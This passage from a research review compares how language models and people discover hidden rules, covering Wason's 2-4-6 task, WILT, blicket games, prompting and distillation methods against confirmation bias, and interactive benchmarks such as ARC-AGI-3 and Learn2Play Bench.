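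This makes GPT-5.2 Pro's caution harder to defend. A model that is right more than 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence should guess at that level under either version of the threshold. About 88% of GPT-5.2 Pro's formal guesses were right, given its 97% success rate and 0.13 wrong guesses per round.

Louapre describes the cautious, bold and balanced models as having different "scientist personalities", which is a strong description for results from a single prompt. Telling GPT-5.2 Pro in one sentence that delay is heavily penalized might remove most of its caution, and Hugging Face lists this as something still to test. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so we can't say whether people would commit at better moments. Wason's students are only a loose comparison, since they didn't rate their confidence in numbers and faced no penalty for a wrong announcement.

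### One guess after thirty free tests

WILT, the 2024 number game by Banatt and colleagues, reverses these incentives. The model can run up to 30 tests without penalty, but it gets only one guess and scores nothing if that guess is wrong. The prompt includes an instruction not to guess unless the model is "quite confident" or has nearly run out of tests. A model should therefore keep testing as long as any remaining test might change its guess.

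None of the 20 models did this consistently. The table shows some of the results, which are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Rules found, out of 50 | Average tests used, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 16.4 |
| o1-mini | 13 | 12.1 |
| o1-preview | 12 | 8.1 |
| ChatGPT-4o, latest version | 11 | 14.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 11 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 6 | 27.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 | 6.8 |

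In one task, o1-preview failed because it guessed too early. The hidden rule was that no number may be larger than the one before it. The model tested five triples of equal numbers, such as 2-2-2, and got a yes each time. Its other four tests, such as 1-2-3 and 1-1-2, all contained a rise and got a no. It then guessed that all three numbers must be equal, with 21 tests left. Testing a descending triple such as 3-2-1 would have shown that this guess was too narrow.

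Many wrong answers were close. For another ten rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the main idea but missed an edge case, such as whether two equal numbers are allowed. Banatt and colleagues suggest that telling models to use more of their tests could help with errors like these.

More tests don't help if the model learns nothing from them. Five of the 20 models averaged more than 26 tests, and they found 11, 6, 3, 2 and 0 rules. DeepSeek-V2.5 repeated an earlier test almost ten times per episode on average, although repeating a triple always gives the same answer. In one episode that it won, where the rule was "all positive", its last five tests were all repeats.

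Banatt and colleagues conclude that the two o1 models did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet because they gathered less evidence. To separate gathering evidence from interpreting it, they also gave each model the tests and answers that another model had collected, without that model's reasoning, and asked for the rule straight away. o1-mini found 19 rules with ChatGPT-4o's tests and 13 with its own. ChatGPT-4o had used only about two more tests per episode, so the improvement probably came more from the kind of test than from the number. o1-mini's main weakness may have been its choice of tests, with early stopping a smaller problem.

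### When stopping a moment later changes the answer

A player can also succeed or fail by luck, depending on when it stops. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) modified the blicket detector so that its rule changes partway through. At first, the machine needs two particular objects together to turn on. After it has turned on three times, it responds to a different object instead, and nobody tells the player. The player, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, can take up to 75 actions and submit its answer at any time.

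The simplest version of the agent answered correctly in 96 of 110 episodes. The table groups these episodes by how many times the machine had switched on before the agent answered.

| When the agent answered | Episodes | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before the third activation | 17 | 17 |
| Right after the third activation | 12 | 0 |
| After at least one more activation | 81 | 79 |

Twelve of the 14 errors came from agents that answered right after the third activation. They gave the only answer their evidence supported, but the rule had just changed. The 17 agents that stopped even earlier got full marks with less evidence. Another version of the agent, which followed a written plan that divided the work into phases, scored lower overall, at 77%. It stopped right after the third activation twice as often, but it was right in 74 of the 75 episodes in which it continued. Alderete and colleagues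 therefore report accuracy separately for the episodes in which the agent could have noticed the change, a measure they adopted only after discovering the problem in an earlier run.

### Deadlines, useless searches and needless checks

Research has found that agents that search for information can stop too early or too late. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents write software documentation, cites SeekBench, a study in which search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of cases. In *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026), agents that kept a list of hypotheses with a confidence for each went on collecting confirming evidence after the answer was clear and ran out of turns. The remedy was to send a message at a set point in the search, telling the agent to answer from what it already had. The best setting for that point was 0.7. At 0.3 the message cut off useful searching,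 and at 0.8 it left too little room to put an answer together.

A fixed stopping point like this is right on average, but it does not depend on what the agent has found. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested whether agents can do better by acting on their own judgments of the evidence. The agents queried a source that might keep failing, and they often queried it again after judging its results useless.

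The study then gave the agents more information, mainly using small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Agents that were told the limit on actions answered at the deadline, whether it was 8 actions or 16. When Qwen3-8B was told that it could answer without evidence, it stopped earlier but no more sensibly. On 55% of the questions where the source would have recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing any real result. Stating a stopping rule helped only partly, and no model matched the success rate it reached when a program enforced the rule. The difficulty for these models lay in acting on a judgment they had already made, though larger models may not share it.

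The deadline result suggests that the number of tests a model runs may not reflect its judgment. Eleusis and WILT each tell the model how many turns it has or penalize it for using them, so a model could time its guess by the turn count and largely ignore the evidence.

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's decision to stop responds to the evidence. In its medical task, one model questions a simulated patient, and a separate model makes the diagnosis from the conversation. Liu and colleagues measure how often the diagnosis would be right after each question. They then compare the first model's stopping points with a baseline that always stops after the same number of questions, set to that model's own average. A model that responds to the evidence should beat this baseline, because it stops early in easy cases and late in hard ones. They found that untrained models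 often stop too early or too late. The same comparison would work in Eleusis, where the program could check the model's tentative rule at its average guessing turn in every round that lasted that long.

### When people keep investigating

People don't always finish a level as soon as they can. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) compared human and model play in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In one game, stepping on a tile turns a key, and the player can finish the level once the key matches a picture at the goal. One turn is enough on the first level, but in 9 of 18 human recordings the player turned the key again before entering the goal. The researchers' own model, a version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, did so in one of four plays.

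Aioanei and colleagues suggest that a drive to understand may explain the human pattern, but they acknowledge that the recordings can't establish a motive. An extra test can also come from confusion, and a count of actions doesn't distinguish that from curiosity. In two of another four plays, the same model turned the key five and nine times on the first level because it had mistaken the match for the end of the level.

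*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that isolates the stopping decision better. Players pay to uncover tiles and then judge which of two options has the higher values, so they must decide when another tile is no longer worth its price. The study found large average differences in behaviour, between 1.07 and 1.65 standard deviations, when it compared 97 people with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These averages also cover a card-sorting task and a gambling task, so they don't show whether the models stopped earlier or later than people.

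## Prompts and training that change how models test

The baseline prompt in the number game explains the task but gives no advice on choosing tests, and models given this prompt mostly chose confirmatory ones. Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts that push the model to look beyond its first idea. Both use methods that psychologists developed for people, and people do much better on Wason's task with these methods. Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models to use one of the methods without the prompt.

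### Asking people for two rules

Ryan Tweney and colleagues introduced the older method, Dual-Goal, in 1980. It is the DAX and MED version of Wason's task described earlier, in which the experimenter asks for a rule for each label. The game is logically the same, since MED is everything that isn't DAX, but the usual success rate rises from about 20% to over 60%.

One explanation for the gain is that people make poor use of a result they hear as "wrong", and the word MED avoids this. Gale and Ball (2006) tested this explanation in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task* by replacing DAX and MED with "fits" and "does not fit" for some participants. People given either pair of labels did better than people on the standard task, so the gain doesn't depend on neutral words.

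Another explanation is that the second rule gives people something else to confirm. Someone who is satisfied that DAX means "equal gaps" may guess that MED means "unequal gaps" and test 1-2-9 to confirm it. The answer is DAX, which refutes both guesses even though the person was only trying to confirm one. The 2006 results fit this account. But in an earlier experiment, Gale and Ball changed the rules so they were no longer exact complements, and people still benefited greatly.

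Gale and Ball (2005), in *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, proposed that looking for two rules helps when it draws attention to the right contrast. In this experiment, 43 students played the Dual-Goal version with 2-4-6 as the DAX example. The MED example was 6-4-2 for 23 of them and 4-4-4 for the other 20. Each student tested exactly ten triples and then had one guess at each rule. Of the 23 students shown 6-4-2, 17 (74%) found the DAX rule, compared with only 4 of the 20 shown 4-4-4, which is no better than people usually do on the standard task. Nobody succeeded without testing at least one descending triple.

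Attention may not be the full explanation, because 6-4-2 is also better evidence. Both MED examples rule out "all even" and "equal gaps", but only 6-4-2 rules out "three different numbers", which some students in the 4-4-4 group announced. Still, the result shows that asking for two rules isn't always enough.

### Training people to think in opposites

Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023), in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, taught people a procedure before they played. The experimenter showed them three shapes and listed features the shapes shared, such as straight sides. To find out whether a feature matters, the player tests its opposite, here shapes with curved sides. If these also fit the rule, straight sides are irrelevant and the player moves on to another feature. The training used shapes because mentioning "odd" or "descending" would have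 given away useful tests for 2-4-6.

Of the 60 people with this training, 47 (78%) found Wason's rule within three announcements, compared with 22 of the 60 without it (37%). The difference was largest on the first announcement, when 27 trained people and 3 untrained people were right. The untrained group's success rate of 5% was well below the usual 20%, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of training on the first announcement. In the trained group, 95% tested a descending triple at some point, compared with 60% of the untrained group.

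The training also made people list features, which might have helped by itself. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) therefore included a group that listed features and then tested triples that had those features. In this group, 38% succeeded, compared with 78% of the opposites group and 37% of the untrained group. The opposites group tested fewer triples per announcement than the untrained group but varied them more, so its advantage seems to have come from better tests.

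These instructions steered the new group towards confirmatory tests, so the study doesn't show how listing features would affect people who could then choose their own tests. The opposites and untrained groups also had the same success counts as in 2023, 47 and 22 out of 60. This may be a coincidence, but I wouldn't count the two studies as independent replications without comparing the raw data.

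### The two methods as prompts

For Dual-Goal, Jhaveri and colleagues changed the prompt to require both a DAX rule and a MED rule on each guessing turn. The program answers each test with "DAX" or "MED", and the judge scores only the DAX rule. The model sees a DAX example but no MED example, so it doesn't get the kind of cue that 6-4-2 gave people.

The Think-in-Opposites prompt keeps the baseline wording and adds a short procedure in which the model picks one feature of the example, imagines a triple that is opposite in that respect, and tests it. If the triple still fits the rule, the feature is probably irrelevant. The prompt ends with an instruction to run tests that both confirm and contradict the model's current idea. This instruction has no equivalent in the training that Branchini and colleagues gave people, and it may cause some of the effect.

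The table shows the share of the 80 episodes that each model solved.

| Setting | Baseline | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With reasoning** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% |
| **Average** | **42%** | **55%** | **57%** |
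| **Without reasoning** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 14% |
| **Average** | **19%** | **25%** | **13%** |

Jhaveri and colleagues' headline result is that the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. These figures match the results for the six reasoning settings when the two prompts are averaged. Across all eleven settings, success rose from 32% to 39%.

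They checked the effects with paired permutation tests, which repeatedly swap the baseline and intervention labels within pairs of matching episodes to see how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. For the reasoning models, both prompts significantly raised success and the I:C ratio (p < 0.00002 for each). For the other models, Think-in-Opposites significantly raised success (p = 0.003) and Dual-Goal significantly lowered it (p = 0.007), but neither prompt significantly changed the ratio.

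With Think-in-Opposites, the models without reasoning wrote only about 6 to 15 tokens per turn. That is enough for a triple or a short rule, but not enough to follow the advice by choosing a feature and working out its opposite. The people in the 2025 experiment, by contrast, wrote down each feature and its opposite before testing.

Dual-Goal also lowered the accuracy of these models' first guesses, made before testing, from 46 correct in 400 episodes at baseline to 33. Having to state two rules at once seems to have made the first one worse. Successes after testing also fell, from 29 to 18. Think-in-Opposites instead doubled them from baseline, to 58, although the I:C ratio hardly changed.

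### Different prompts help with different rules

Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the benefits aren't concentrated in a single type of rule, which is fair for Think-in-Opposites but not for Dual-Goal. The next table pools their results for the six reasoning settings.

| Rule family | Baseline | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 31% | 46% | 45% |
| Parity | 26% | 50% | 38% |
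| Sign | 14% | 26% | 72% |
| Number properties | 65% | 71% | 57% |

Sign rules make up fewer than a fifth of the episodes, but they account for 52 of the 73 episodes the models gained overall with Dual-Goal. Success on number properties fell. A model that has to describe the triples that don't fit may be more likely to think of negative numbers, which would help with "all positive" but not with "all cube numbers". This explanation is speculative, but it would resemble how the triple 6-4-2 helped people notice order.

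### When advice against confirmation bias was not enough

An earlier pilot had less success with advice. In *Numberwang*, eggsyntax and ncase (January 2025) tested 11 models on ten hidden rules about lists of whole numbers, giving them three lists that fit each rule to start from. The researchers spent about seven hours refining the prompt, which included instructions to avoid confirmation bias. On average, the models found 11% of the rules. Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four and o1-preview three, while the other nine found one or none.

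In about a quarter of cases, mainly with the smaller models, the answer wasn't in the required format. Otherwise, eggsyntax and ncase identified confirmation bias as the main reason for failure. Models often didn't try to refute their guesses despite repeated instructions to do so. Some added special cases to a refuted guess instead of dropping it.

The pilot had no version without the instructions, so the instructions may have helped a little. It also tested models from a time when few reasoned at length, and in the number game, models without reasoning also gained little from advice. The kind of advice may matter, since "Avoid confirmation bias" names a mistake, whereas Think-in-Opposites gives the player a way to construct the next test. Human experiments suggest something similar. According to Branchini and colleagues, telling people to seek disconfirmation helped in a card game, but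 in a harder version of 2-4-6 it helped only when combined with the DAX and MED labels.

### Training a model to test without the prompt

A prompt has to be present in every game. Jhaveri and colleagues tried to make the change permanent through distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the output of another (the teacher). The two can also be copies of the same model. The procedure had four steps:

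1. The teacher played 1,600 episodes with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, using rules that don't appear in the final test.
2. The researchers took each test the teacher had proposed, along with its reasoning and the conversation leading up to it. They kept unsolved episodes too.
3. They replaced the Think-in-Opposites instructions at the start of the conversation with the baseline prompt and trained the student to produce the teacher's response.
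4. The student played the 80 test episodes with only the baseline prompt.

The training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(yᵢ | baseline conversation, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where yᵢ is the i-th token of the teacher's response. The loss is low when the student finds each of the teacher's tokens likely, so the student learns to respond as though it had received the advice. The researchers left out Dual-Goal because it changes the format of the answers.

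They also trained Qwen3-8B on transcripts that Qwen3-32B had produced with the ordinary baseline prompt. This shows how much a student gains from a larger teacher without the advice. All the models in the table had reasoning switched on. The last column gives their success in the blicket game, which none of them had trained on.

| Model | Number game | I:C ratio | Blicket game |
|---|---|---|---|
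| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 0.15 | 32% |
| … with the opposites prompt | 36% | 0.35 | 40% |
| … trained on its own opposites transcripts | 35% | 0.31 | 34% |
| … trained on Qwen3-32B's baseline transcripts | 44% | 0.22 | 36% |
| … trained on Qwen3-32B's opposites transcripts | 59% | 0.38 | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 0.14 | 57% |
| … with the opposites prompt | 61% | 0.54 | 86% |
| … trained on its own opposites transcripts | 64% | 0.33 | 77% |

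In the number game, training each model on its own transcripts helped about as much as the prompt did. The gain is clear for Qwen3-32B (p = 0.0003) and borderline for Qwen3-8B (p = 0.053). Qwen3-8B improved most when trained on the larger teacher's transcripts, but some of that gain did not come from thinking in opposites. The teacher's baseline transcripts alone doubled its success rate to 44%, slightly above the teacher's 41%, without significantly raising its I:C ratio (p = 0.18). Transcripts made with the opposites prompt added another 15 percentage points.

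Training on a narrow game can damage a model's other abilities. Jhaveri and colleagues checked for this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

### The blicket game and the preference for OR

The blicket game tests whether the training carries over to a different kind of rule. GX-Chen and colleagues had already used it to show that models handle some causal rules much better than others. In their version, a machine responds either to any active object (the OR rule) or only to all the active objects together (the AND rule). The agent moves one object at a time for up to 32 steps, then says which objects are active. Agents did worse with the AND rule, especially with eight objects rather than four.

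GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the AND rule isn't inherently harder, because a program that always chose the most informative action solved both kinds of game every time, in a similar number of steps. When they gave the models that program's observations, success on the AND rule improved, so poor exploration was part of the problem. But only deepseek-reasoner came close to perfect, which means the other models also struggled to interpret good evidence.

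GX-Chen and colleagues then gave models examples suggesting which rule the machine followed, followed by ambiguous evidence about new objects. Most models leaned towards OR even when the examples pointed to AND. Human adults did the same in earlier experiments, while four-year-olds correctly inferred the AND rule. The researchers suggest that models may have picked up this bias from text written by adults.

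The gap still exists in some newer models. In the 2026 experiment by Samiei and colleagues, deepseek-reasoner found the rule and objects in all 24 OR episodes but only 8 of 24 AND episodes. GPT-5 had almost no gap, succeeding in all 24 OR episodes and 22 of the AND episodes. Unlike GX-Chen and colleagues, Samiei and colleagues think the AND rule requires more evidence. Even the people who solved it needed more tests.

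Models don't resemble people in all their causal reasoning. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on 11 judgments about an effect with two possible causes. Most models reasoned in a more rule-like way than people and didn't make people's typical errors.

GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the preference for OR by changing which rules the agent considers. The model proposes several hypotheses, and a procedure discards duplicates and treats the rest as equally likely, so an AND hypothesis that the model would normally consider unlikely gets the same weight as an OR hypothesis. The model then chooses actions to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. Think-in-Opposites, by contrast, leaves the model to think of alternatives itself.

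### Transfer to blickets

Jhaveri and colleagues used 192 blicket episodes with four or eight objects, two or three of which were active. They added a third rule, XOR, under which the machine turns on only if exactly one active object is on it. As in the number game, the model alternated between guesses and tests for 45 turns. A correct guess had to name both the active objects and the rule.

An adapted Think-in-Opposites prompt raised the reasoning models' success rate by an average of 9 percentage points (p < 0.00002). More than half of this gain came from Qwen3-32B, whose success rate rose from 57% to 86%. For models without reasoning, the I:C ratio rose slightly but the success rate didn't change. Qwen3-32B without reasoning ran more disconfirmatory tests with the prompt, but its success rate fell from 64% to 56%.

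The training transferred reliably to blickets only in the larger model. Qwen3-32B, trained on its own number-game transcripts, gained 20.3 percentage points on blickets (p < 0.00002). Qwen3-8B gained 2.1 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.67). When the small model was trained on the larger one's opposites transcripts, its success in the number game nearly tripled, but it gained only 6.3 points on blickets (p = 0.15). It may have learned how to vary numbers without learning a strategy it could apply to objects.

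With the blicket prompt, the trained Qwen3-32B scored 85%, about the same as the untrained model with that prompt, so training added little to the prompt's effect. This would be expected if training and the prompt encourage the same behaviour.

### Transfer to mathematics

Jhaveri and colleagues also tested whether the trained models were better at abandoning wrong answers to mathematics problems. They used AIME 2025, a competition for strong secondary-school students, and BeyondAIME, a harder set. They told the model when its answer was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. A problem counted as solved if any of the six attempts was right.

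| Model | AIME 2025, untrained | AIME 2025, trained | BeyondAIME, untrained | BeyondAIME, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 80% | 52% | 54% |

This time the small model benefited more. Its gains were significant on both sets (p = 0.039 and p = 0.041), while the larger model's were not (p = 0.69 and p = 0.75). The significance test counts only the problems that either the trained or the untrained version solved, but not both. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the published figures imply that the trained version alone solved ten problems and the untrained version alone solved two.

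The evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest. Jhaveri and colleagues ran four comparisons, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons would put both significant results above 0.05. The small model's results are also odd, since the same training hardly helped it on blickets, which are much closer to the number game.

A more basic problem is that the comparison model had no extra training. Fine-tuning on thousands of long conversations might make a model's later attempts more varied, whatever strategy those conversations contain. Training a second copy of Qwen3-8B on its own baseline transcripts would show whether the opposites strategy matters.

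### Ability and default habits

A few sentences of advice can raise Qwen3-14B's success from 34% to 48%, so its baseline score reflects what the model does when nobody suggests a strategy, as well as its ability. The same is true of people's scores. *Utilities in the 2-4-6 Task* concludes that by default, people see more use in sequences that get a yes, but they can produce and understand negative tests when these clearly help them reach their goal.

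The self-trained models support the idea that habit is part of the problem. Qwen3-8B learned from its own transcripts rather than a stronger model's, yet it did about as well as it had with the prompt. It could apparently already run better tests but didn't by default. Habit can't explain everything, though, because the model still failed nearly two thirds of the episodes.

A prompt can also supply part of the ability that a test is meant to measure. A large part of solving Wason's task is working out that you should vary one feature at a time, and the Think-in-Opposites prompt tells the model to do this. The prompted score is more useful to a laboratory that will write detailed instructions for its research agent, while the baseline score better predicts what a model will do when its user doesn't know that the model needs advice.

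The prompt also affects comparisons between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Qwen3-14B shrinks from 39 percentage points at baseline to 20 with Dual-Goal. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B does better than Llama-3.3-70B at baseline, but worse with either of the other prompts.

### Whether disconfirmatory testing caused the gains

The prompt experiments are better evidence about causes than the correlations between models, because the same model plays the same episodes and only the instructions change. They show that the instructions caused the higher success rates, but not necessarily by increasing disconfirmatory testing. The instructions may also have changed how long the models reasoned, which rules they thought of and how they varied their tests.

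Some of the results do fit the disconfirmation account. Both prompts raised the I:C ratio of every reasoning model, and models whose ratio rose more tended to improve more. The rank correlation between the two changes is about 0.53 across the 12 combinations of model and prompt, but these combinations include only six models, each counted twice.

In other cases, success rose with little change in the ratio. Think-in-Opposites raised QwQ-32B's success from 50% to 59%, but its ratio only rose from 0.36 to 0.37. With Dual-Goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14 of the 15 episodes with sign rules, up from 6, but its ratio on those rules only rose from 0.51 to 0.52. Extra reasoning may explain some of the gains, since Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as much per turn with Dual-Goal, but it can't explain QwQ-32B's improvement, because that model wrote less with Think-in-Opposites than at baseline.

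Disconfirmatory testing probably helps when a guess is too narrow, as the earlier analysis of Wason's task implies, but the prompts must also help in other ways. To isolate the effect of the tests, an experiment could have a program choose them instead of the model. The program would use the Python version of each guess to pick a random triple that fits the guess in one condition and a random triple that doesn't in the other. The model would only make the guesses, with the same prompt in both conditions, so any difference in success would come from the kind of test.

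## Rule discovery inside larger interactive environments

In the number game, testing 1-2-3 produces an answer and changes nothing else. In a video game or a simulated world, a test can also shift objects, use up a turn or lose the player a life, and the player may not be able to return to the earlier state.

This makes controlled experiments harder. Suppose an agent steps on a red tile and a wall disappears. The tile may have removed the wall, or the wall may always disappear after ten moves. To find out, the agent has to run a disconfirmatory test by returning to the start and waiting ten moves without touching the tile.

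Four benchmarks place rule discovery inside larger interactive environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of visual games by the ARC Prize Foundation, which also makes the ARC-AGI puzzles. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. The other two, *AdaExploreBench* and *Learn2Play Bench*, use text.

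| Benchmark | What is hidden | What the player can do | When it ends | What the score rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | A game's controls, rules and goal | Press up to five keys, undo, click on a cell | When the player finishes all levels or uses too many actions | Finishing levels in few actions |
| AutumnBench | How a grid world changes | Move, click, wait, reset | When the player chooses to stop exploring and completes a test | Correct answers in the test |
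| AdaExploreBench | Which features of a case determine the best response | Query invented cases, then respond to given ones | After the last batch of given cases | Good responses |
| Learn2Play Bench | The rules of a text game | Pick from a list of valid actions | After five or ten episodes | Points in the game |

The rules in Learn2Play Bench often contradict common sense. For example, a player in one game can get closer to a promotion by taking a co-worker's lunch, but diligent work does nothing for their career. AdaExploreBench sets its cases in fields such as finance and healthcare, and the player picks one of four responses, ranging from weakest to strongest. The rule may, for example, require several conditions at once or any one of them. Partway through, the rule changes without warning. A new feature replaces one of the relevant features, and another relevant feature starts to have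 the opposite effect.

### What a test costs

ARC-AGI-3 charges for every test. If people needed h actions for a level and the agent needed a, the agent's score for that level is

level score = (h ÷ a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating people. Suppose that a level takes 10 actions for someone who already knows the rules, and that the human figure is 20. An agent that spends 10 actions exploring and 10 finishing the level scores 100%. If it explores for 30 actions, it scores only 25%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls this a quadratic exploration penalty.

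The penalty discourages blind trial and error, but it also applies to careful checking. An agent whose first idea happens to be right loses points if it tries to refute the idea before acting on it. However, the instructions don't include the scoring rules, so models can't deliberately trade caution for points.

To save money, the foundation also stops an agent that uses five times as many actions on a level as humans do. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, since such a level would earn at most 4%. But the levels come in order and the later ones carry more weight, so an agent stopped for learning slowly on the first level also loses the points it would have earned by playing the rest well.

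The other benchmarks restrict or penalise exploration less. AutumnBench gives no rewards during exploration and sets no time limit for models. AdaExploreBench lets the agent query an unlimited number of invented cases. In Learn2Play Bench, an episode spent exploring lowers the player's average score but not its best score, so the two scores reward different behaviour.

### Late-2026 scores and the effect of memory

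When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By November, several models scored close to 100%. The table's figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Keeping only its own notes | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
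| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two columns differ in what the model retains. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and a summary replaces the oldest parts of a long conversation. The higher scores of the two GPT models and Gemini 4 Argon come from this second setup, and those of the other two models probably do too. ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Opus 5.5.

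OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters. The original test program discarded a model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

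The results for GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion. With only its notes, it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With its reasoning kept, it scored 98.4% and 98.6%. The lower scores were mostly due to the model losing rules it had already discovered.

The number game also deletes a model's reasoning after every turn. The model probably loses less there because it can still see the full record of play, but repeating the game with the reasoning left in would be worthwhile.

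The lower scores are useful too, since an agent on a long project may have to rely on its notes, and bad notes can mislead it. In a Learn2Play game about combining ingredients into gems, after one combination failed, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 noted that it should avoid many others, including one that would have worked. With Kimi K3, giving the model complete records of earlier episodes led to better results than any of the four methods that condensed them into lessons, strategies or workflows. With Opus 5, however, two of those methods achieved higher best scores than the complete records.

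Good notes can also help a weaker model perform well. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes agents that test ideas about a game with short sequences of actions, then record confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses in files. Using an open model on a single graphics card, this system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Frieder credits many design and training choices, so the files alone don't explain the result.

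### The human baselines

Most people score below 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation invited members of the public to 90-minute sessions in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game without instructions. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it, excluding people who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

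The foundation also says that people can solve all of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of its ten testers finished it. So, as in DiG-bench, a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

AutumnBench also sets a high human standard, by using the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores on each problem as the human result. Warrier and colleagues, who recruited 517 people online, chose this percentile because they thought that low scores often reflected a lack of effort. Each model had one attempt. On a problem with a right or wrong answer, the human result is full marks if at least five of the 20 people succeed. Some problems ask the player to choose among six pictures. If all 20 people guessed at random, the human result would be full marks on about 23% of these problems, compared with 17% for a single guess.

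People beat all five models on every type of task in AutumnBench. The gap is probably real, but its size depends partly on the choice of percentile. The models, which include o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 and are much less capable than those that now finish ARC-AGI-3.

In Learn2Play Bench, how the models compare with humans depends on which score you use. The next table gives scores out of 100 for the two strongest models and the best human records.

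| Player | Best episode | Average episode |
|---|---|---|
| Best human record | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| Best three human records | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 |

The study concludes that top human players reach higher peak scores than the best agent. But it compares human records selected for their peak scores with model scores averaged over three runs. Opus 5.5 already matches the average of the best three students on peak score and beats the best human record on average score. It would very likely beat a typical student on both.

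### Reward, prediction and stated rules

None of these main scores requires the player to say what the rule is. This avoids having to judge different wordings and lets people and models show what they know by acting. But a player can know a rule and still score badly. In a Learn2Play game about a haunted inn, an agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests, but then assigned them without planning ahead and left a later guest without a safe room.

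Learn2Play agents could collect points without learning all the rules, because they sometimes found a strategy that partly worked and repeated it instead of testing alternatives. Similarly, one ZendoWorld agent labelled most scenes correctly but rarely found the rule.

AdaExploreBench scores both kinds of knowledge. The agent earns rewards for good responses and must also name the features that matter, once before the rule changes and again at the end. The first column below shows response quality, where 0 is random choice and 100 is perfect. The other two show an F1 score, which falls if the agent omits correct items or adds wrong ones.

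| Model | Responses | Features named | Changes named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 78.3 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 73.8 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 78.1 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 65.9 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 56.7 | 10.0 |

DeepSeek named the features almost as well as Gemini but chose much worse responses. To choose a response, the agent has to know how the features combine as well as which ones matter. A benchmark that scored only the named features would have given the two models similar scores.

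GPT-6 Sol described the changes poorly, yet its responses barely improved when the researchers removed the changes. It may have adjusted its behaviour without being able to describe what had changed. The changes may also have affected few of its responses, since the benchmark is designed to keep their effect moderate.

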